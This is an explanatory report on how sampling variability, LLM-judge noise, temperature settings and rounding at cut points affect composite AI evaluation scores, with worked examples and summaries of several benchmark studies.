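# Sampling variability and rounding in composite evaluation scores

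## How an evaluation run becomes a single grade

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a system a set of tasks and scores the results. Many evaluations score several aspects of performance, such as accuracy and honesty, then average those scores and round the average to a whole number, a star rating or a letter. When an evaluator repeats the test on the same system, the scores often differ somewhat because chance affects both the system's answers and the grading. If the average is close to the boundary between two grades, a change of a tenth of a point can shift the result by a whole grade. School examinations have the same problem, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from educational measurement, where researchers have studied it since the early twentieth century.

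### From answers to a grade

A run is one complete execution of an evaluation. It starts with the items (the individual questions, tasks or prompts), continues with the system's answers and ends with the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It uses "protocol" for everything the evaluator has to decide: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the system and how to score the outputs.

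Multiple-choice items are simple to score because a program can check each answer against a key. Essays have no key, so the evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding points, and a grader applies it. The grader is now often a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that underlies chatbots. An LLM that grades another system's output this way is called an LLM judge.

A rubric often splits performance into sub-dimensions, each with its own score, called a sub-score. The network's guide recommends measuring the components of a skill separately, so that one does not distort the measurement of another. The evaluator then averages the sub-scores, with or without weights, to get a composite score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define composites a little more broadly, as weighted sums of component scores. A weighted average is a weighted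 sum whose weights add up to one.

The last step turns the composite score into a grade using cut points, the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins. If the evaluator rounds to the nearest whole number, the cut points fall at 2.5, 3.5 and so on. On other scales, people have to choose them, and Zieky and Perie point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that every method for doing so involves judgement.

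### BenGER, a benchmark with a pass mark

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) ran a real evaluation of this kind in *BenGER*, testing twelve LLM systems on exam-style German law cases that each call for a long written solution. They wrote 15 new cases and took 581 more from a law journal, and each system produced one solution per case. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, an expert's reference solution and the system's solution, and scored the system's solution on ten dimensions.

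Each of the ten dimensions is weighted by the maximum number of points it can earn. A correct result can earn 20 points, legal knowledge and the application of the law to the facts 15 each, and four other dimensions, including spotting the legal issues, 10 each. Organisation, terminology and formalities share the remaining 10. The ten scores add up to a raw score out of 100, which a conversion table turns into a grade on the 0 to 18 scale used in German law examinations. A raw score of 39 to 49 becomes a 3, 50 to 53 becomes a 4, which is the lowest passing grade, and 54 to 56 becomes a 5.

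If the judge gives a solution 49 points, it fails. It would pass with one more point on any criterion, even terminology, which is worth at most 3 points.

Nagl and colleagues convert each solution to a grade before averaging over the cases, and this order matters. On the 15 new cases, the systems Qwen3.5-122B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the same mean raw score, 49.4 and 49.3. Qwen3.5-122B had the higher mean grade, 4.33 against 4.00, but it passed six cases (40%) while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven (47%), a difference of a single solution. Which system did better therefore depends on whether one compares raw scores, grades or pass rates.

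### Expected score, standard deviation and standard error

Chance affects scores in an evaluation like BenGER in several ways. An LLM usually generates each piece of text by sampling from possible continuations, some likelier than others, so repeating a request tends to produce a different solution. The judge generates text the same way and may score the same solution differently a second time. A different choice of cases would also change the scores. Sampling variability means differences in a score that come from which outputs, items or raters happened to be sampled.

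The invented numbers below show five runs of one evaluation on one system. In each run, an LLM judge gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each of five sub-dimensions, and the evaluator takes the unweighted average of the five scores and rounds it to the nearest whole number.

| Run | Accuracy | Honesty | Completeness | Clarity | Safety | Composite score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
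| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |

The expected score is the average composite score over very many runs of the same evaluation on the same system. Nobody observes it directly, but the mean of these five composites, 3.4, is an estimate of it.

Educational measurement has a close equivalent in the "true score", which Lee and Harris describe as the expected value of observed scores over repetitions of a measurement. They add that there is no single true score, because the investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a matching distinction for AI between performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and performance across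 the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who collects new answers to the same questions is estimating performance on the fixed set. To estimate performance across the wider universe, the evaluator also has to allow for the chance that other questions would have been harder or easier.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single score from the average. In the table, the composites lie 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 from their mean. The squares of these distances add to 0.40. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs, the usual correction when the mean is an estimate) gives 0.10, and the square root of that, about 0.32, is the standard deviation.

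A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. The mean of five runs varies less than a single run does. If the runs are independent, the mean's standard error is the standard deviation of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it is 0.32/√5, or about 0.14. An evaluator who has only the result of run 5 would estimate the expected score as 3.8, with a standard error of 0.32, but couldn't calculate that standard error from one composite score.

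The items inside a single run offer a partial way round this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a large unseen pool and splits the score on each one into two parts:

score on item *i* = average score the system would get on item *i* + a random part that averages zero

The standard error of the run's mean score is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. This formula needs only one run, but it requires that the evaluator drew the items independently.

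### Bias and variability

A score can be wrong because of variability or bias. Variability makes the score too high in some runs and too low in others by chance, and these errors cancel over many runs. Bias is the error that remains in the average.

If the judge in the table favours long answers and this adds 0.3 to every composite, the five composites become 3.5, 3.9, 3.7, 3.3 and 4.1. Their mean is 3.7 and their standard deviation is still 0.32. A thousand further runs would produce a very precise estimate of 3.7, but the spread of the scores would not reveal the error. The expected score is therefore a property of the whole evaluation, including the judge, and not a direct measure of the system's quality. Lee and Harris note that in school tests, systematic influences such as a rater's bias threaten validity (whether the test measures what it should), but estimates of reliability rarely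 take them into account. Detecting bias requires an outside reference, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

BenGER reports measurements of both variability and bias. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same LLM-written solutions three times, its scores for a given solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 raw points, roughly the width of one grade just above the pass mark. To measure bias, Nagl and colleagues had five other LLM judges score the same systems' solutions to the 15 new cases, and compared all six judges with human graders who did not know who or what had written each solution. The lenient judges scored LLM-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the humans did. The share of these solutions that passed ranged from 58% under the strictest judge to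 88% under the most lenient. After the researchers corrected each judge's scores for their average difference from the human graders' scores, the range was 46% to 62%. The judges ranked the twelve systems in nearly the same order throughout, so their bias affected the grades far more than the ranking.

A judge with low bias can still be wrong about a particular solution. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for human-written solutions almost exactly matched the human graders' scores on average, but the typical gap on a single solution was about 11 points. Some of that gap is noise in the human grades, since the human graders also disagreed widely among themselves.

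### A five-dimension example

The judge in the table can serve as a standard example if its scores are specified exactly. On each of the five sub-dimensions, it gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5, with an expected score of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs. A judge would match these figures if it gave a 2 in 12% of runs, a 3 in 44%, a 4 in 36% and a 5 in 8%. The evaluator averages the five sub-scores with equal weight and rounds to the nearest whole number. Halves round up, though an average of five whole numbers never ends in exactly .5.

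We start by assuming that the five sub-scores are independent, so a lucky draw on accuracy doesn't change the chance of a lucky draw on clarity. This is a simplification, because all five describe the same answers, and an unusually good set of answers could easily raise several of them together.

The scoring format is realistic. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), two LLM judges scored 3,200 AI-generated test items on several dimensions, using whole numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each judge's scores over the items, averaged the two judges' means, and multiplied by 20 to get a 100-point scale, on which a mean of 3.4 would be 68.

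Probabilities for the example come from a normal approximation, which treats the composite score as if it followed a bell curve. This is not exact, because an average of five whole numbers moves in steps of 0.2. But for the pattern of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s above, the approximate chance of a composite above 3.5 differs from the exact chance by less than half a percentage point.

A plain average has no upward bias. If every sub-score averages 3.4 over many runs, so does the composite, and the high runs balance the low ones. It is therefore not obvious how one run could make a system look better than it is.

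The balance holds over many runs, but a published grade often rests on one. Run 5 in the table scored 3.8, which is 0.4 above the expected score of 3.4, by luck alone. Rounding widened the gap to a whole grade, because 3.4 would round to 3 and 3.8 rounds to 4. Run 4 was unlucky by the same amount, at 3.0, but still received a 3, the grade the expected score would have given. For a system with an expected score of 3.6, just above the cut point, the same bad luck would lower the grade and the same good luck would leave it unchanged. If a developer carries out all five runs and publishes run 5 because it scored highest, the result is no longer due to chance alone, because choosing the highest score favors lucky runs.

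## How much scores change when the same system is run again

When an evaluator repeats an evaluation, the score can change because the system's word choices are partly random, the judge grades differently or the items are new. Tiny arithmetic differences can also affect which word the system produces next, even when its software makes no random choices. If the system uses tools, such as a web browser, they may respond differently from one run to the next.

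### Temperature

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the number for token *i*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator or the provider chooses. Lowering it makes the most likely token even more likely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with the numbers 2 and 1. The first token has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2.

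The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token affects the probabilities of the next, so one different draw can change the rest of the text.

The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so in theory the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

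### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the arithmetic most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An LLM adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that differences this small usually don't change which token is most probable. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can, and the text then continues from a different word.

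The order of the additions changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the routines that run on the chips split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the resulting differences build up through the layers of the model and from one token to the next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that the routines can give exactly the same result every time for a given batch. Users still see different answers because the same request lands in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, but it doesn't solve this problem.

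Thinking Machines Lab also published routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some serving software has begun to adopt them. The chip type, chip count and number format can also change the output. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own machines can hold all of this constant, but one who uses a company's online service usually can't.

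### Ten runs of each coding agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary for agents, which are LLM-based systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The study used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Automated tests check whether the fix works, so no judge adds noise to the scores.

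The researchers tested three models, each in two scaffolds (programs that pass the model's commands to the computer and return the results) and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developer suggests. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the share of tasks solved in four of the configurations.

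| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and scaffold, and the standard deviation was higher for some. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in the nano-agent scaffold, although it made no clear difference to the third model, Devstral-2, in the same scaffold. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise may therefore leave the noise in place and lower the system's score.

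A rough calculation gives a spread of about this size. In the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If it had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of a 500-task run would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points. The measured value is lower because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and these tasks add little noise. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about √10 times the measured value, or nearly 5 points.

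Results on individual tasks change much more between runs than the overall score does. The same agent solved an estimated 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. This means it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others. The overall score stayed fairly steady because the gains and losses in each run mostly cancelled out.

### How small differences grow

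Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delays the split by removing the random draw, but token 56 is still very early in an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens.

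In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a widely used web framework, steps through pages of results. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then the first planned to search for the relevant code, and the second planned to check the Django source code. After this small difference, the first attempt searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first then broke the file by inserting the new code in the wrong place, but the second found the right place and solved the task.

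An agent's tools can also cause or widen such splits between runs. A command may time out on a busy computer and return an error instead of a result. Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate the effects of tools from those of arithmetic, so their figures at temperature 0 include both. They expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this.

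Some benchmark designers try to keep the environment constant. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications. The researchers ran their own copies of the software, locked the versions and data, and restored the same starting state before each task. Scores still varied between attempts. For four models tested three times each, the best attempt at each task scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt.

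### Reasoning tests and programming contests

Scores also vary between runs for systems other than agents. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies 30 times each on six tests, which included number puzzles, coding, science questions and sonnet writing. A reasoning strategy here is a procedure for using a model, such as asking it several times and taking a vote.

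A system's 30 scores often overlapped with those of its rivals. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the top strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the top model beat its nearest competitor in 88%.

Potatmitis and colleagues looked for the cause of the spread in scores by changing one thing at a time. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.35 and then to 0 did not consistently change the spread. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average scores but did not change the spread. Setting models to reason for longer raised the cost without making the scores more stable.

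One change did help strategies that build a solution in steps and score the partial solutions to decide which to pursue. On a number puzzle where a program can compute the correct scores, the researchers replaced the strategies' approximate scoring with exact scoring, and the results became both better and more consistent. This fits the Django task, where an early choice of direction decided the outcome. The researchers did not establish what causes the rest of the variation at temperature 0. Possible causes are batching and the random choices that some strategies make.

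The largest swings come from a study of competitive programming. Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, rates participants with the Elo system from chess. If one participant's rating is *d* points above another's, their chance of doing better is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, entered five models in the same eight past contests three times and calculated their average ratings.

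MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. Under the Elo formula, a participant rated 349 points higher should do better 88% of the time, so two runs of the same model look like clearly unequal competitors. DeepSeek v3.1 gained 215 points between its first and third runs, while Kimi K2's scores stayed within 29 points of each other.

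Scores vary so much here because they depend on few problems, and a single hard problem can change them greatly. In one contest in the hardest division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points. That difference alone would shift an average over eight contests by about 168 points.

Zheng and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the choice of items. DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2070 on contests from the second-hardest division and 948 on contests from the easiest, a gap of 1,122 points, even though an Elo rating should in principle allow for the strength of the other participants. An evaluator decides which contests to use, so this gap is not chance in the same sense as the differences between runs. But a reader who doesn't know which contests were used can't tell whether a high rating is due to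 a strong model or a favourable selection.

### A judge that scores the same text again

Researchers measure how much of the variation comes from the judge by having it score the same texts again, as Nagl and colleagues did in BenGER. Sunkavalli (2026) did the same on a larger scale in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Twelve LLM judges scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. They gave five sub-scores, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000.

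When a judge rescored the same essay, the totals had a standard deviation of about 43 points, slightly more than one step on one sub-score. If the five sub-scores vary independently and equally, each has a standard deviation of about 43/√5, or 19 points, roughly half a step. The five-dimension example in this report assumes 0.8 of a step, which would be high for these judges alone, but the example covers full runs, in which the system's answers also change.

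Setting the temperature to 0 reduced variation more for these essay judges than for the coding agents. It removed all of the variation for one judge and at least 38% for the others. A likely reason is that the judges wrote only a few numbers, which left little room for an early difference to grow.

Some sub-dimensions are harder to score consistently than others. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three LLM judges rate the same news summaries three times, from 1 to 5, on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They measured each judge's agreement with its own earlier ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was high for two of the judges on coherence and factual consistency, but low for all three on fluency. Alpha can be low when nearly all the texts deserve the same score, even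 if the judge rarely changes its rating by much, so the fluency result doesn't necessarily mean that the ratings moved by large amounts.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports the variation in score units. GPT-4o Mini judged 200 examples per task ten times on each of several measures. The researchers then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores, using a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval was 0.009 wide for factual correctness and 0.021 wide for noise sensitivity, which is how easily irrelevant material causes a system to make errors. These widths are small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but similar to the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

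### Judges at temperature 0

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how consistent an LLM judge is under conditions that should make it as stable as possible. The test used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Yorke kept the answers fixed, set the temperature to 0 and used one fixed version of the judge, GPT-4.1. Three runs on the same day gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed result between two runs, for example from a win to a tie.

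The overall score moved so little because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two repetitions, results on 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Results changed most often on prompts where a separate repetition had produced a tie, at 43% of the time, compared with about 5% where the judge had a strong preference. Even the small changes in the overall score moved the same model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28.

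Yorke also tried instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning. Between 2% and 7% of results changed, compared with 18% to 21% when the judge reasoned first. This again suggests that small differences grow more in longer text, although these instructions differed in other ways too. The verdicts were not necessarily better. The judge called far more ties, and the overall score fell by about 4 points.

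Judges also differ in how stable they are, so a figure for one may not apply to another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on the same cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

A judge can give very stable scores even when it samples at random, if the question is narrow and there are many items. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, the judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times, and no model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017. Checking a list of facts leaves less to interpretation than choosing the better of two good answers, and averaging over 9,045 answers removes most of the remaining variation.

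A provider can also replace the judge with a newer version. When Sunkavalli compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newer judge scored the same essays 133 points lower on average, three times the standard deviation from repeated scoring. An evaluator who repeats a test months later, using a judge model name that now points to a new version, could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the system being tested.

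### What each experiment holds fixed

These figures are hard to compare directly because each experiment lets different things vary.

| Study | What can differ between repetitions | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | The agent's output, because of sampling or arithmetic; tool responses | Tasks, automated tests |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | The system's output; choices within the strategy; the judge on one of the six tests | Items, prompts |
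| Zheng and colleagues, repeated runs | The model's output | Contests, test cases |
| Shi and colleagues | The agent's output; the judge on some checks | Tasks, starting state of the software |
| Sunkavalli; Haldar and Hockenmaier; *MÖVE*; *ListQA* | The judge's output, because of sampling or arithmetic | Texts, scoring instructions |
| Yorke; Ayyagari | The judge's output at temperature 0 | Texts, scoring instructions |

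Some evaluators also use an LLM to write the rubric. This adds another source of variation because a new rubric may contain different requirements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) separates this from the judge's noise. The researchers first had a judge score 400 pieces of code five times against fixed rubrics, then generated new rubrics to measure the two effects together.

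A full repeat of an evaluation changes both the answers and the judge's scores, and *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, warns against confusing the two. An evaluator can separate them by storing the answers and having the judge score them again. If the two kinds of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance between full runs = variance from new answers + variance from scoring the same answers again

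The five composite scores in the invented table at the start of this report have a variance of 0.10. Suppose the evaluator has the judge score each run's answers several more times and finds a variance of 0.04 among the composite scores for the same answers. The judge then accounts for 0.04 of the total variance and the system's answers for 0.06. Better scoring could remove the judge's part, but the other 0.06 would remain because the system performs better in some runs than in others.

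## When averaging sub-scores cancels noise and when it does not

In the five-dimension example, each sub-score has a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs. The composite score varies less than that because a chance high score on one dimension often offsets a chance low score on another. The reduction is smaller when the five scores tend to rise and fall together.

### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator averages *k* sub-scores, each with a standard deviation of *s*. The correlation *r* measures how closely two sub-scores move together across runs. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in step, 0 if they have no tendency to move together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

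In each run, a sub-score misses its own expected value by some error, and the composite's error is the sum of these errors divided by *k*. Squaring the sum produces *k* squared errors, each of which averages *s*² over many runs. It also produces *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different errors, each of which averages *rs*². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance:

variance of the composite score = (*ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*²) / *k*² = (*s*²/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

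A Carnegie Mellon University lecture derives the same formula to explain random forests, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The trees all learn from the same data, so they share some errors, much as five sub-scores do when the same judge scores the same answers.

In the example, *s*² is 0.64 and *k* is 5, so *s*²/*k* is 0.128. If the sub-scores are independent, *r* is 0 and the composite's standard deviation is √0.128, or 0.36. If *r* is 0.5, the variance is three times as large and the standard deviation is √0.384, or 0.62. That is less than a quarter below the standard deviation of a single sub-score, whereas averaging independent sub-scores cuts it by more than half.

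An evaluator with several runs can check whether the sub-scores are correlated by comparing the composite's variance with the sum of the sub-scores' variances divided by *k*², which is the variance the composite would have if they were uncorrelated. In the invented table of five runs, the sub-scores have variances of 0.30, 0.30, 1.30, 1.30 and 0.80, which add up to 4.0, and 4.0/25 is 0.16. The composite's variance was only 0.10, so the errors happened to offset each other slightly more than independent errors would. Five runs are far too few to establish a negative correlation, though, and sub-scores from a real judge are more likely to have a positive one.

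### Adding more dimensions

The formula can also take this form:

variance of the composite score = *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*k*

The second term shrinks as the evaluator adds dimensions, but the first does not depend on *k*, so the standard deviation cannot fall below *s*√*r* (when *r* is zero or more). One can picture each error as the sum of a part common to all the sub-scores and a part of its own, and averaging cancels only the parts that are not shared.

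The table shows the composite's standard deviation when *s* is 0.8.

| Number of dimensions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five dimensions to a hundred lowers the standard deviation by only 0.05. In general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones (Clemen and Winkler, 1985, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*). For *k* sub-scores with correlation *r*, that number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five sub-scores with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the equivalent number never exceeds two, however many sub-scores are added.

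### The case for many criteria

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, an internet forum post, recommends averaging to make LLM judges' scores more stable. The evaluator has an LLM devise one or two dozen criteria and uses the same set for every text. The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 10, ideally in a separate request, and the evaluator averages the scores. The post argues that this average will vary less than a single overall score, even if each criterion score is noisy.

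According to the post, the criteria can be fairly arbitrary. For a poem, they might include whether the first sentence is strong and whether the conclusion is effective. Poorly chosen criteria make the grade less accurate but have little effect on its consistency.

The formula supports much of this. If each criterion score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the errors are independent, the average of 12 criteria has a standard deviation of 0.35, and the average of 24 has one of 0.24. This calculation applies whether or not the criteria are good. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.88 and 0.87, so adding the second 12 criteria barely reduces the noise. The post also assumes that an overall score is about as noisy as a score on one criterion, and it offers no measurements. A judge that considers several qualities before giving an overall score may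 already be doing some of the averaging.

Errors on separate items can be nearly independent. In Yorke's repeated comparisons, 56 results changed in one direction and 49 in the other. That difference of 7 is no larger than chance would produce, since deciding each direction by coin toss would typically give a difference of about √105, or 10. Changes that favour one side do not cancel. The instructions to give a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of the results and lowered the score by about 4 points. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the results but moved the score by only 0.49.

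Noise is harder to cancel by averaging sub-scores than by averaging separate items, because an unusually good set of answers can rightly raise several sub-scores at once. Separate calls to the judge do not remove this source of correlation.

### The halo effect

The judge can also add correlation between sub-scores. A rater who likes an essay's argument may score its grammar generously too. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces its study in human raters to Thorndike's work in 1920. In the paper's main experiments, the LLM judges consider one criterion at a time to avoid this effect.

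Error shared between sub-scores is hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several ways. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian practice essays, the average correlation between a judge's five sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and was 0.64 for the human scores. Most of this correlation reflects real differences between the essays. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the sub-dimension, and then correlated the residuals. These correlations averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

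Sunkavalli also asked whether LLM judges show more halo than people. A first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and scoring criteria for the two groups. In a second comparison, which used the same essays and criteria for both, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the same human raters' halo figures changed greatly depending on how the model was fitted.

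When six of the cheaper judges scored each sub-dimension in a separate call, the leftover correlation fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In the five-dimension example, that change in *r* would lower the composite's standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.46, still well above the 0.36 for independent scores.

This is only a rough guide, since the leftover correlations are not exactly the *r* in the formula. They also include any consistent preference the judge has for a particular essay. Such a preference raises several sub-scores together in every run, so it biases the composite without making it vary. To estimate *r* itself, an evaluator has to repeat the evaluation on the same system and see which sub-scores change together.

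### Factor collapse in Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges distinguish between criteria at all. They used Arena-Hard Auto, which is from the same family of benchmarks as Yorke's test. Four judges compared models' answers to 500 prompts with a baseline model's answers. In a single pass, each judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-point scale, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and gave an overall verdict. The judges had instructions not to mix the criteria.

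Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation (the correlation between two orderings) above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five supposedly distinct criteria behave almost like one. If chance errors in the five-dimension example were correlated at 0.93, averaging would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.80 to 0.78.

The correlation of chance errors is probably much lower than that. The models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a gap that wide would show up on nearly every criterion even with a perfect judge. Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate some of the criteria in isolation. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models largely held. They take this as evidence that scoring everything in one pass did not cause the problem, but we would also expect the ranking to hold if the better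 models really were better on each criterion.

Feuer and colleagues then tested how well the five ratings explained the judge's own overall verdict. They fitted one equation that predicts the verdict from a weighted sum of the ratings, and a more flexible one that also includes the ratings' squares and products. The table gives the share of the variance in verdicts that remained unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
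|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how far the judges strayed from their instructions. The judges had to reconsider the weights for every task, and an equation with one fixed set of weights treats these adjustments as unexplained. Technical failures may also contribute. The software failed to extract 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings, depending on the set-up, and recorded "no preference" instead. For GPT-4o-mini, it failed on only 0.06%.

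In the five-dimension example, the sub-scores fully explain the composite because the evaluator calculates it from them. The result matters more for the forum post's proposal to replace an overall verdict with an average of the criteria. If the verdict depends on things the criteria leave out, the average measures something different, no matter how little it varies.

### Precision and accuracy

A precise score has little variability, but an accurate one also needs little bias. Bias and variance combine in a standard formula:

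mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a single overall score has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is then 0.8. An average of five independent criteria has a standard deviation of 0.36. But if the criteria omit something important and this biases the average by 0.8 points, its typical error is √(0.64 + 0.128), or 0.88, which is larger than the single score's.

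In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a rubric makes LLM grading more accurate. Five LLMs graded argumentative essays, biology answers, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. In one method, the LLM read the complete rubric and gave a single score. In another, a second LLM split the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and an optimisation program set their weights using artificial examples. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler methods, including the single rubric, which came closer to human experts' scores.

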